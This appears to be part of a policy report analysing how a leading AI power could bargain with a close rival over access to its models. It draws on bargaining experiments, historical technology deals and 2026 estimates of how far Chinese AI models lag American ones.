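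For a more distant follower, the experiments suggest that the leader may get more than the theory predicts. With a catch-up time of fifteen years, the follower's fall-back is worth only 223, and the theory predicts that it will pay 392. If it responds to its fall-back half as strongly as the theory predicts, it pays about 448. So as the catch-up time falls below about seven years, the leader may lose bargaining power both because the delay value is smaller and because the follower can no longer be drawn towards an equal split of the whole.

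This depends on the negotiators treating the whole 993 as the amount to divide. If they think only about the benefits during the seven months, an equal split of the gain gives the same payment of 32. People sometimes accept an equal split even when it costs them money. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which subjects who bargained face to face often divided the money equally, although some could have had much more without a deal. The subjects also had to sign a record of their agreement together, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on their advantage. A government seems unlikely to give away most of the value of its AI programme for that reason.

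A bigger worry is that close rivals may fail to agree at all. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) had one player claim a share of a sum while the other either made a claim or left with a fixed payment. If the second player left, the first got nothing. If the two claims added up to more than the sum, neither player got anything. The second player usually stayed when the fixed payment was small but often left when it was larger, even though both players could have gained from a deal.

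Binmore and colleagues argue that people learn by trial and error to claim large shares faster than they learn to leave enough for the other side. A close rival would have good reason to fear a leader who had learned to claim large shares. In the running example, the rival could expect to gain by staying only if it trusted the leader to claim less than 50 out of 993. In real diplomacy, unlike in this game, negotiators who ask for too much can usually try again. But when the possible gain is small, a slight misjudgement can eliminate it, and a leader used to bargaining with weaker states could easily ask for too much.

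It also matters that no court can enforce the deal. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) studied agreements between people who prefer to keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation. The model that best fitted the results combined the outside-option rule with a condition that the agreement must not tempt either side too much to break it. If states behave this way, some divisions that look acceptable to both sides would not last, because one side would soon gain too much by cheating.

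None of these experiments involved governments, and the subjects knew the sum they were dividing. An AI leader and its rival may disagree about the value of the model and the catch-up time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people use a known fall-back than about whether two states would agree on what the fall-back is.

### Influence through trade

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that one country gains influence over another because it can interrupt their trade. He held that the amount of influence depends on how much the other country gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and whether powerful groups there have come to live off the trade and will press their government to protect it. Nazi Germany's trade policy largely prompted the book.

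Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe was the main example. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two percent of Germany's trade. Bulgaria would have struggled to find other buyers quickly, but Germany could have replaced Bulgarian goods fairly easily.

The adjustment time in Hirschman's argument plays the same role as the catch-up time in the delay-value formula, but Hirschman measured it from the moment trade stops, when the weaker country may already have reorganised its economy around that trade. Suppose the rival accepts access to the leader's model and closes its own project, so that it would need two years to replace the model if the leader withdrew it. The rival would then lose 181 from a withdrawal, although the offer was worth only 57 in delay at the start. Threatening to withdraw the model could therefore give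 the leader much more influence than first offering it did.

A rival that foresees this can keep its own project going, and a large state probably would. Bulgaria had few such options. Germany was also a military threat to its neighbours, so it is hard to tell how much of its influence came from trade. Hirschman's argument is therefore more useful for explaining why a state might become dependent than for predicting what a close AI rival would concede.

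### Symphonie and Ariane

Two agreements about space technology are closer to the AI case, because each linked access to an advanced technology to a specific concession. In the first, the recipient was a few years from having its own version of the technology.

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to launch the satellites on Europa II, a European rocket, but it failed on its only flight in November 1971 and the European governments gave it up in 1973. The United States was willing to launch the satellites on condition that they remained experimental and did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation it had led in creating. France and West Germany accepted, and NASA launched the first satellite in December 1974 and the second in August 1975.

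By then Europe was already working on a replacement, Ariane, a rocket that could put communications satellites into high orbit. European governments approved its development in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979, five years after NASA launched the first Symphonie. In the running example, a wait that long gives a delay value of 393. Waiting for Ariane would also have left nearly finished satellites ageing on the ground, so it is easy to see why the two governments accepted the American terms.

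The concession lasted as long as the satellites, which operated into the 1980s, but it gave the United States no similar control over satellites that Europe launched itself. In June 1983 Ariane launched a satellite for Europe's own regional telephone and television service. That October it launched one for Intelsat, the organisation that the American condition had protected.

The timing fits the rule, but other things explain part of it. European members of Intelsat had separately agreed to avoid causing it significant economic harm, so the American condition partly repeated an existing obligation, which did not end when Ariane flew. France had also wanted its own rockets since well before Symphonie, and had launched a small satellite by itself in 1965, so it might have built something like Ariane anyway.

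Still, the American condition gave supporters of a European rocket a strong argument by showing that a country without its own launcher might have to accept another country's limits on how it used its satellites. A recipient that resents an offer's conditions may therefore spend more on a substitute and catch up sooner. The delay-value formula misses this effect because it treats the catch-up time as already fixed when the leader makes the offer.

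### Russia's missile exports

The second agreement offered India a benefit that it could not produce itself. In 1991 the Soviet space sales agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to sell India rocket engines that burned extremely cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and in May 1992 it imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency.

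In September 1993 Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed several agreements. Russia promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that limit exports of missile technology. It would still sell India finished engines, but not the technology for making them. The United States opened the commercial launch market to a limited number of Russian launches until the end of 2000, and the two countries agreed to collaborate on a space station. NASA paid Russia about $400 million for joint work in the following years.

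Russia already had excellent rockets and a working space station, so it had little technical catching up to do. It lacked money and permission to launch Western satellites, most of which contained American parts and needed American export licences. Better engineering would not have provided either. If the rival can never supply the benefit to itself, the delay value in the running example is the full 1,000.

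Russia kept some of its promises for a long time. It withheld the engine technology from India, which first successfully flew a rocket with its own engine of this type in 2014. It also became a full member of the missile regime in 1995. But in 1998 and 1999 the United States sanctioned Russian institutes and companies that it accused of helping Iran's missile programme. In 2000 Congress restricted American payments to Russia for the space station unless the president certified that such help had stopped. A benefit that the recipient could not replace therefore did not guarantee full compliance, and Moscow may have struggled to control every institute that needed money.

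It is also unclear how much the benefits contributed to Russia's concession. The United States had already imposed sanctions and could have extended them, so the agreement was partly a case of compellence. Russia was in a deep economic crisis, and President Boris Yeltsin wanted good relations with the West. The Americans also had their own reasons to bring Russia into the space station, including saving money and giving Russian rocket engineers work at home. With so many causes at once, we can't tell from this case what the benefit was worth, only that a state will accept export limits alongside a benefit of this kind.

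A leading AI power controls some benefits of the Russian kind, such as permission to sell in its home market. A foreign laboratory that matches the leader's best model still needs that permission to sell to the leader's companies and government. Access to the model itself is more like a launch for Symphonie, except that a close rival may wait months for its own version, while Europe had to wait five years.

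## Estimate how long the rival needs to catch up

Estimates differ on how many months a close AI rival would have to wait. For Chinese laboratories in 2026, they range from under two months to almost a year. Many of these estimates measure the lag, but the delay-value formula uses the catch-up time, which is a forecast.

### From lag to catch-up time

Gan derives a formula that connects the two. Capability in this model is a single number, and the leader is ahead by G. Each month the rival gains a fixed amount a from its own research and a fixed share d of the remaining gap from copying, so it advances by a + dG. (This d is unrelated to the one in Rubinstein's bargaining model.) If the leader halts, the rival draws level after ln(1 + dG/a)/d months. Copying contributes less as the gap closes, so near the end the rival depends almost entirely on its own research.

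If we measure capability in months of the leader's normal progress, the rival in the running example, which is seven months behind, has a gap of 7. If it has been keeping pace with the leader, advancing by 1 a month, and 80% of this comes from copying, then a is 0.2 and d is 0.8 divided by 7, or about 0.114. When the leader halts, the rival still advances by 1 a month at first, but its pace falls to 0.6 when the gap has halved and to 0.2 when the gap closes. The formula gives a catch-up time of 14 months, twice the initial lag.

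| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time if the leader halts (months) | Delay value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 57 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 78 |
| 80% | 14.1 | 111 |
| 94% | 21.0 | 160 |

Gan's main case assumes that a rival with a six-month lag has a catch-up time of twelve months. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a copying rate that reproduces them. At that rate, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, which accounts for 81% of its progress at the start. The same scenario allows a lead of four to eight months. Nobody has measured the copying share directly, but for that range of leads and a twelve-month catch-up time, the simple formula implies a share between 94% and 58%.

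Under Gan's numbers, the follower's own research also achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. That looks low for China, where Moonshot AI trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in 2026. If a rival does more of its own research than Gan assumes, a halted leader stays ahead for less time. The catch-up time can even be shorter than the lag. In one of Gan's variants, the follower is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It catches up in 4.4 months because it has more computing power than the leader had when making the same progress.

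But the leader will usually keep advancing. In that case, under Gan's equations, a rival that is keeping pace also keeps advancing by 1 a month and reaches today's frontier in seven months, whatever share of its progress comes from copying. So the lag is a reasonable first estimate of the catch-up time for a model that already exists, and the longer times in the table apply only if the leader would have stopped anyway. If the leader keeps advancing but hides its newest systems, the rival has less to copy, and the catch-up time is probably between the lag and the times in the table.

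This estimate assumes that the rival progresses as fast as the leader did. If it progresses 20% more slowly, catching up takes almost nine months instead of seven.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

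Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. Between January and May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. In that estimate, an open model counts as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average is six months. These figures cover many of the same models as the Chinese figures, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight.

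More recent scores from Epoch AI, as of 1 September 2026, let us calculate the lag for individual models. Each of the five models below set a new Chinese record. Each lag is a range based on the release dates of the record-setting American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Lag on release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 |
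| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |

The lag seems to have shrunk by about two months over eight months, but the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which fits a lag of about three to eight months. The lag on release day is also shorter than the usual lag, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch's data had passed Kimi K3, and the lag had grown to six or seven months.

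In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, from mathematics to cyber attacks. CAISI estimated the ability of each model it compared and the difficulty of each task together. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. V4 Pro also ranks just below GPT-5 on Epoch's scores, but Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro, ranks higher, at five to six months behind. Eight months is therefore a fair estimate of DeepSeek's lag at that time, but probably too long for China as a whole.

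CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, released in June. The model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cyber.

Kimi K3 made some observers think that America had lost its lead in AI. Estimates of a six-to-12-month lead had reassured American policymakers, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had already described the gap as "effectively closed", and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low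 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The China Daily article reports that the firm's estimate fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September.

By late November, some coverage suggested the opposite. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

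All of these figures are about the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), gives one of the few forecasts of the catch-up time. It estimates when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Extending the trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, and extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave late December 2026. The blogger counts from Mythos Preview's launch, which makes the wait about nine to 11 months. For a rival considering an offer, however, the wait starts on the day of the offer. Counted from mid-July, when the forecast was published, the wait was five to eight months, with uncertainty ranges running from about three months to 11. The forecast also relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, converted from an index that Anthropic uses.

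### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months. On a public test based on a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model in the comparison scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and the best American model 78%. Companies can train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap for this reason.

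CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and Epoch's scores support its estimate. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 lower than the model's developer did. The developer placed its coding ability between two American models that were less than three months old, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older American model on PortBench.

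Even independent tests can give different estimates of the gap if they measure different skills. On an index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind. The same calculation on Epoch's broader index gave about five months.

Percentage gaps cause a different problem, because their size depends on where the scale starts. On the Epoch AI index, Kimi K3 scored 3.2% below Claude Fable 5, the best American model in the data, but even GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 22% below Fable 5. Dividing a score gap by the frontier's yearly rise converts it into time. Epoch's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Kimi K3's 5.2-point deficit is worth a little over four months. The gap can therefore look "effectively closed" in percentage terms while Chinese models are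 still four or five months behind.

The size of the gap between two models still affects the value of an offer, but it does so by changing b, the yearly benefit, without changing T. If the models are almost equally useful, an offer of the better one is worth little, however long the rival would have to wait.

Most published measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and Epoch's September data still had no score for it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models, which would make the true lag longer than the published one. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would shorten the lag. Outsiders therefore can't be certain whether the published figures are too high or too low, though Epoch also thinks they probably understate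 the lead of the closed American models.

General ability is a poor guide to particular skills, especially in cyber security. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026) reports joint tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

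In the other test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

The tests were preliminary and did not measure the lag in months. Even a short lag in cyber can leave a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 performed like an American model only four months older, but it scored 21% on the browser test while Mythos Preview scored 57%, because American cyber ability had jumped in between. If the leader offers a rival the use of a system like Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in the rival's software, the general lag of four or five months is a poor guide to how long the rival would take to build its own.

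### How to make an estimate

The estimate should start from the particular benefit on offer, not from a general ranking of countries. It can then proceed in four steps.

1. **Name the exact capability.** "Advanced AI" is too vague. A model as good as the best one on public sale in America is a usable target, and so is a system that can take over a browser through half of a known set of flaws. The description should include the amount of use. A rival may have an equal model in its laboratory but too few chips to run it for a whole economy, and as in the sensor case, it has not caught up until it can put the capability to work. Running costs differ as well, and not always in the leader's favour. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

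2. **List the routes to it.** The rival can do its own research, copy the leader's methods, steal the model or get an equivalent from another supplier. Research and copying usually happen together, so one estimate based on the lag covers both. Theft ends the wait as soon as the rival can run the stolen model, which makes past lags a bad guide to it. For states without strong laboratories, which depend on another supplier, the relevant figure is Epoch's four to six months for open-weight models. If the rival can already buy the same thing on the open market, its catch-up time is zero.

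3. **Take the fastest route, allowing for luck.** With certain dates this is simple. With uncertain ones, the rival gets whichever route happens to succeed first, so the expected wait is shorter than that of the best single route. Suppose, for illustration, that research and copying would take nine months on average, another supplier 18 and theft 36. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding every month, independently of the others, their monthly rates add up and the average wait is about five months. The delay value falls from 70 to 41. This exaggerates the effect for research, which rarely finishes in the first few weeks, but minor routes can still make a noticeable difference together.

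4. **State a range.** It should allow for the error in the scores, the time since the last release and the small chance of a very long delay, as in the earlier example of the project that takes five years.

The 2026 evidence supports a catch-up time of roughly four to nine months for a Chinese model to match the best American model on public sale. The lower end is close to Kimi K3's lag at release. The upper end allows for the slower progress that Ahmed describes, and scaling01's central forecasts of five to eight months fall inside the range. The seven months used so far is therefore a sensible middle value. Across the range, the offer would be worth between 33 and 72 with the running example's benefit and discount rate. These estimates are for general ability, and the wait could be considerably longer for the hardest cyber tasks or for a model that the leader has kept to itself.

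Such an estimate soon goes out of date. The release of Kimi K3 immediately shortened China's lag, and two American releases could just as quickly lengthen the time China needs to match the newest model. A leader should repeat the estimate shortly before making an offer, and again if the talks last more than a few weeks.

### Whose estimate counts

The rival decides whether to accept the offer, so its own estimate of the offer's value is the one that matters. In the China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts the gap at two to three months. If the Chinese government expected to catch up in two months, it would value the offer in the running example at 17. If the American government relied on the eight months CAISI found for V4 Pro, it would value the same offer at 64.

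Suppose the leader asks for the inspections from the earlier example, which reduce the deal's value to the rival by 20. The leader thinks the rival would gain 44 overall, while the rival expects to lose 3. The rival will refuse, even if the leader is right about the eight months. The leader may then conclude that the rival is hostile or hiding something, when they only disagree about when the rival will catch up.

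The rival usually has better information about how long it needs, because it knows about its own unreleased models, its stock of chips and perhaps what its spies have obtained. But its government may get much of this information from laboratories that want funding and so have good reason to sound close to success. A government that judged V4 Pro by DeepSeek's published results would have thought it was two months behind. Not all Chinese experts agree with Zhang. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government-linked research academy, says that Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

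The rival negotiators' statements about their catch-up time are weak evidence of what they believe, because they can bargain to concede less by claiming to be close. Their government's behaviour is better evidence. If it spends heavily on access to the leader's models, for instance, it probably doesn't expect to match them in two months.

A leader that thinks its rival is too optimistic can try to persuade it otherwise. The two sides could agree on tasks that neither has seen, and let the rival's own engineers run both countries' models on them. Publishing another benchmark is unlikely to help, because the rival has no reason to trust a test that the leader designed. The joint test would reveal something about the leader's model, but much less than the offer itself would.

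The rival may also correct its mistake as time passes. Suppose the true wait is eight months and the rival expects two. Three months later it still has no equal model, and its engineers now correctly forecast another five. The offer's true delay value has fallen from 64 to 41, but the rival's estimate of it has risen from 17 to 41, so the rival may now accept the inspections it refused before.

Overestimating the catch-up time is more dangerous for the leader than underestimating it. A rival that expects to wait two years may agree to strict limits in return for access, then find after a few months that its own laboratories have caught up. The leader would then be relying on a promise that the rival no longer thinks worth keeping.

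## Correct the estimate for fear, distrust and dependence

The delay-value formula includes only the value of getting the benefit sooner. But a rival government may also save money by accepting, fear what the leader could do with its lead, doubt that the leader will keep its word, or hope to learn from the leader's model. Some of these raise the offer's value and others lower it. Several matter much more at one end of the range of catch-up times than at the other.

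### Money saved on research

As with a patent licence, an offer is worth more if it saves the rival development costs, which come to $26 billion in the running example. But the remaining costs shrink as the rival's catch-up time falls, so this saving can't keep the offer valuable.

A company willing to use someone else's model could save a lot of money by skipping both the experiments and the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more on computing power for experiments than on their final training runs. A state that insists on keeping its own laboratories would save almost none of this money.

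### Danger during the wait

The yearly benefit b covers only what the rival could do with the model, and leaves out what the leader could do to the rival before the rival catches up. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the extreme case, which they call *trampling*, as the United States using a decisive advantage in AI to undermine another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, since the leader would also have to protect itself against retaliation. But a government that believes the danger is real may still act on it, even by attacking first.

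Suppose the rival sees a 1% chance each year that the leader will use its advantage in this way, and values the loss at $10,000 billion. The expected loss is then $100 billion a year, equal to the benefit of the model itself. At a catch-up time of seven months, an offer that removed the danger completely would be worth $113 billion, twice the delay value.

A leader needs time to turn a better model into a military advantage. If that takes a year, a rival that catches up in seven months is never in danger, so the offer has no security value for it. A rival that needs five years to catch up would be exposed for four of them, and removing that danger would add 298 to the offer's delay value of 393. So fear normally adds most to offers that are already valuable, and adds little to an offer made to a close rival.

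The exception is a small initial lead that could compound into a much larger one, a possibility Patell and Guest mention. A rival that takes this seriously can't rely on its engineers' estimate of seven months, because it may never catch up. If it sees a 5% chance of never catching up and a 95% chance of catching up on schedule, permanent access would be worth 104 instead of 57, with almost half of the 104 coming from the 5% chance.

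That extra value depends on the leader continuing to supply the model after it becomes dominant, when it would have the least reason to keep its promise and would be able to break it. If the rival expects the leader to break the promise, the offer is worth 57 again, or slightly less.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and more powerful. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and because power may change the people who hold it. The leader also can't prove its good faith by spending money in advance, because a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than an honest one by keeping them calm, and would be just as willing to spend it. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen argues that if other states come to believe the United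 States could soon defect with little consequence to itself, they may refuse agreements of any kind that they would otherwise want, whether or not the belief is true.

The objection is strongest if the rival is certain both that the leader will become dominant and that it wants to abuse that position. Patell and Guest point out that real governments will be unsure about both, so a partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. A rival may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until the situation changes. This helps a close rival most, since it needs to trust the leader for months instead of decades. But it takes less reassurance to prevent a war than to get a rival to accept inspections. The leader also gains from reassuring a frightened rival even if it gets no concession in return, so it may offer the reassurance for nothing.

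The type of benefit the leader offers also matters. Access through the leader's own computers gives a rival almost no protection, because the leader can switch it off at the start of a crisis. Copies of the model's weights, chips already in the rival's data centres, and repairs the rival had made to its software with the leader's help would all still work. A rival worried mainly about its security should value these far more than monitored access, and will push for what Justen calls power-sharing.

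### The risk of being cut off

A leader might withdraw a benefit for reasons other than dominance. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards. No foreign customer had broken an agreement. A rival therefore has to allow for accidents and policy changes in the leading country as well as deliberate pressure.

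If the leader is equally likely to cut off access at any moment, at a rate h per year, the rival can add h to its discount rate when valuing the access. The offer is then worth (b/(r + h))(1 − e^(−(r+h)T)). The formula assumes that a rival that loses access is no worse off than if it had refused the offer, because its own project has continued at full speed.

That may be too optimistic. If the rival's ministries and companies switch to the leader's model, the rival's own laboratories lose revenue, user feedback and probably some of their staff. The rival may then reach the same capability later than it would have without the deal. The delay does no harm while access continues, but if the leader cuts off access, the rival has to wait longer for its own model.

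The table below assumes a cut-off rate of 20% a year. The last column also assumes that the deal delays the rival's own model by 17 months, so a catch-up time of seven months becomes two years.

| Catch-up time without the deal | No cut-off risk | Cut-off risk of 20% a year | Cut-off risk and a slower home programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 57 | 54 | 26 |
| 1 year | 95 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 years | 393 | 259 | 205 |

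The risk of a cut-off matters most for long waits, because the leader has more time to change its mind. It takes 34% off the value for a five-year wait but only 6% for a seven-month wait. Dependence matters most for short waits, because a close rival has more to lose relative to what it gains. The same 17-month slowdown takes another 21% off the value at five years, but about half at seven months. If the slowdown delayed the close rival's own model to three years from now, the offer would be worth slightly less than nothing, and the rival should refuse it even if the leader asked for no concession.

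These figures also use a fixed cut-off rate. Hirschman argued that a leader has more to gain from threatening to interrupt a trade once the other side relies on it, so the rate may rise as the home programme weakens.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made Kimi K3, shows how much a company can lose by relying on a foreign supply. It trains its models on rented computers abroad, and on 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models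 for distillation*, contrasts Moonshot with Z.ai, which has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. This unfinished substitute gives Z.ai only partial protection, because the new rule could delay its next large model too.

Moonshot had not shut down a project of its own in return for the computers, and without rented computers it might have had no comparable model. Its case is therefore good evidence of the harm a cut-off does, but weak evidence that access slows a home programme. Such a slowdown is plausible, and may help explain why Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia chips, but any estimate of its size is a guess. A rich government could also prevent the slowdown by paying its laboratories to continue. The subsidy would then be the cost of dependence, and should be subtracted from the value of the offer in place of the slowdown.

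### Does the rival mind if the leader gains more?

So far we have assumed that the rival judges the offer only by its own gain. Political scientists disagree about whether states judge agreements that way. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state also worries about its partner's gain, because the partner may later become an enemy and use that gain against it. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. The value of k is small between friends and large between enemies.

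In the deal where inspections cost the rival 20 and are worth 200 to the leader, which spends 7 on providing the model, the rival gains 37 and the leader 193. A rival that ignores the gap between these gains accepts. By Grieco's formula, a rival refuses if k is more than about 0.24, meaning that it minds each dollar of the gap more than about a quarter as much as it values a dollar of its own gain.

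A shorter catch-up time makes refusal more likely. At four months the rival gains only 13 while the leader still gains 193, and a k of 0.07 is enough to stop the deal, compared with 0.64 at one year. The delay value falls with the catch-up time, but inspections stay just as useful to the leader, so the agreement looks increasingly one-sided. As in Nash's solution, the remedy is a larger offer. If the leader adds 78 to the original offer, both sides gain 115 and k no longer matters.

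Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem is serious mainly when only two states are involved. With many states of similar size, one that refuses a useful agreement because its partner would gain more will fall behind the others that accept such agreements. His argument does little to reduce the problem in AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, explained the concern differently. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gets ahead can sometimes use its advantage to attack. Cooperation fails if fighting would do little harm to the states involved, because a state that gains less from an agreement may later lose everything. If fighting would do them great harm, neither side can exploit a modest advantage, and both can accept unequal gains.

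Powell's account seems the most useful for two close AI rivals. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes fighting extremely destructive, so a gap of 156 in the gains from a commercial agreement should not stop them from making one. The concern about unequal gains would return if either country came to believe AI could make an attack safe. But that is the fear of trampling, and an analyst who has already included it in the security value should not count it again through k.

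Leaders have the same worry about helping a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list the risk that even joint work on safety could improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. They also describe a transfer that avoided this problem. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely and were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But the designs were a gift, and it is hard to see what concession the Americans could have demanded for something they wanted the Soviets to have.

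### Learning from the leader's model

A rival with access to the leader's model can use it to improve its own, mainly through distillation. The rival sends the stronger model thousands or millions of tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Suppose this speeds up the rival's next model, so that it matches the leader's next system in five months instead of seven, and that the next system is also worth 100 a year. The two months saved are worth about 16, which raises the value of the present offer from 57 to 73. When the leader later offers its next system, the delay value will be 41 instead of 57, because the rival will already have received the difference.

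The leader loses two months of its lead as a result. If it values them at 16 too, the cost of the offer rises from 7 to 23, and the two sides still have 50 to divide. But a leader may value its lead more highly for military reasons, or because it wants time to work on safety. If the two months are worth 60 to it, the offer costs 67, and only 6 remains to divide. If they are worth more than 66, no price is acceptable to both sides.

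There is little doubt that Chinese companies use distillation, but how much it speeds up a rival is disputed. Toner (2026), a researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told a US Senate committee that the evidence that they do it was strong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

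The best general estimate of how much computing power distillation saves is in an Epoch AI article from April 2026, though the evidence for it is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the saving was several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that single tests are a poor guide. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. From such cases Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but probably can't make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Training a new model also takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders keep improving theirs.

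Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the gains are largest for skills that a company has not yet learned to train itself. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter, doubts that the overall effect could easily be expressed in months. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Anthropic's models by February 2026. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion for the comparable stage of training, so this was enough to make a real difference, though Lambert does not think it was crucial.

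Distillation may also be becoming less important. The best models now owe more to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Lambert makes this argument in *How distillation is used today*, and also thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3. But a report described in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train it. Anthropic's account fits Lambert's view better, since the distillation campaigns it describes mostly targeted the company's weaker Opus models.

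American officials put the effect much higher. CyberScoop reported that three US security agencies had called distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying better engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because the American view supports tighter controls and the other view makes the Chinese companies look more capable.

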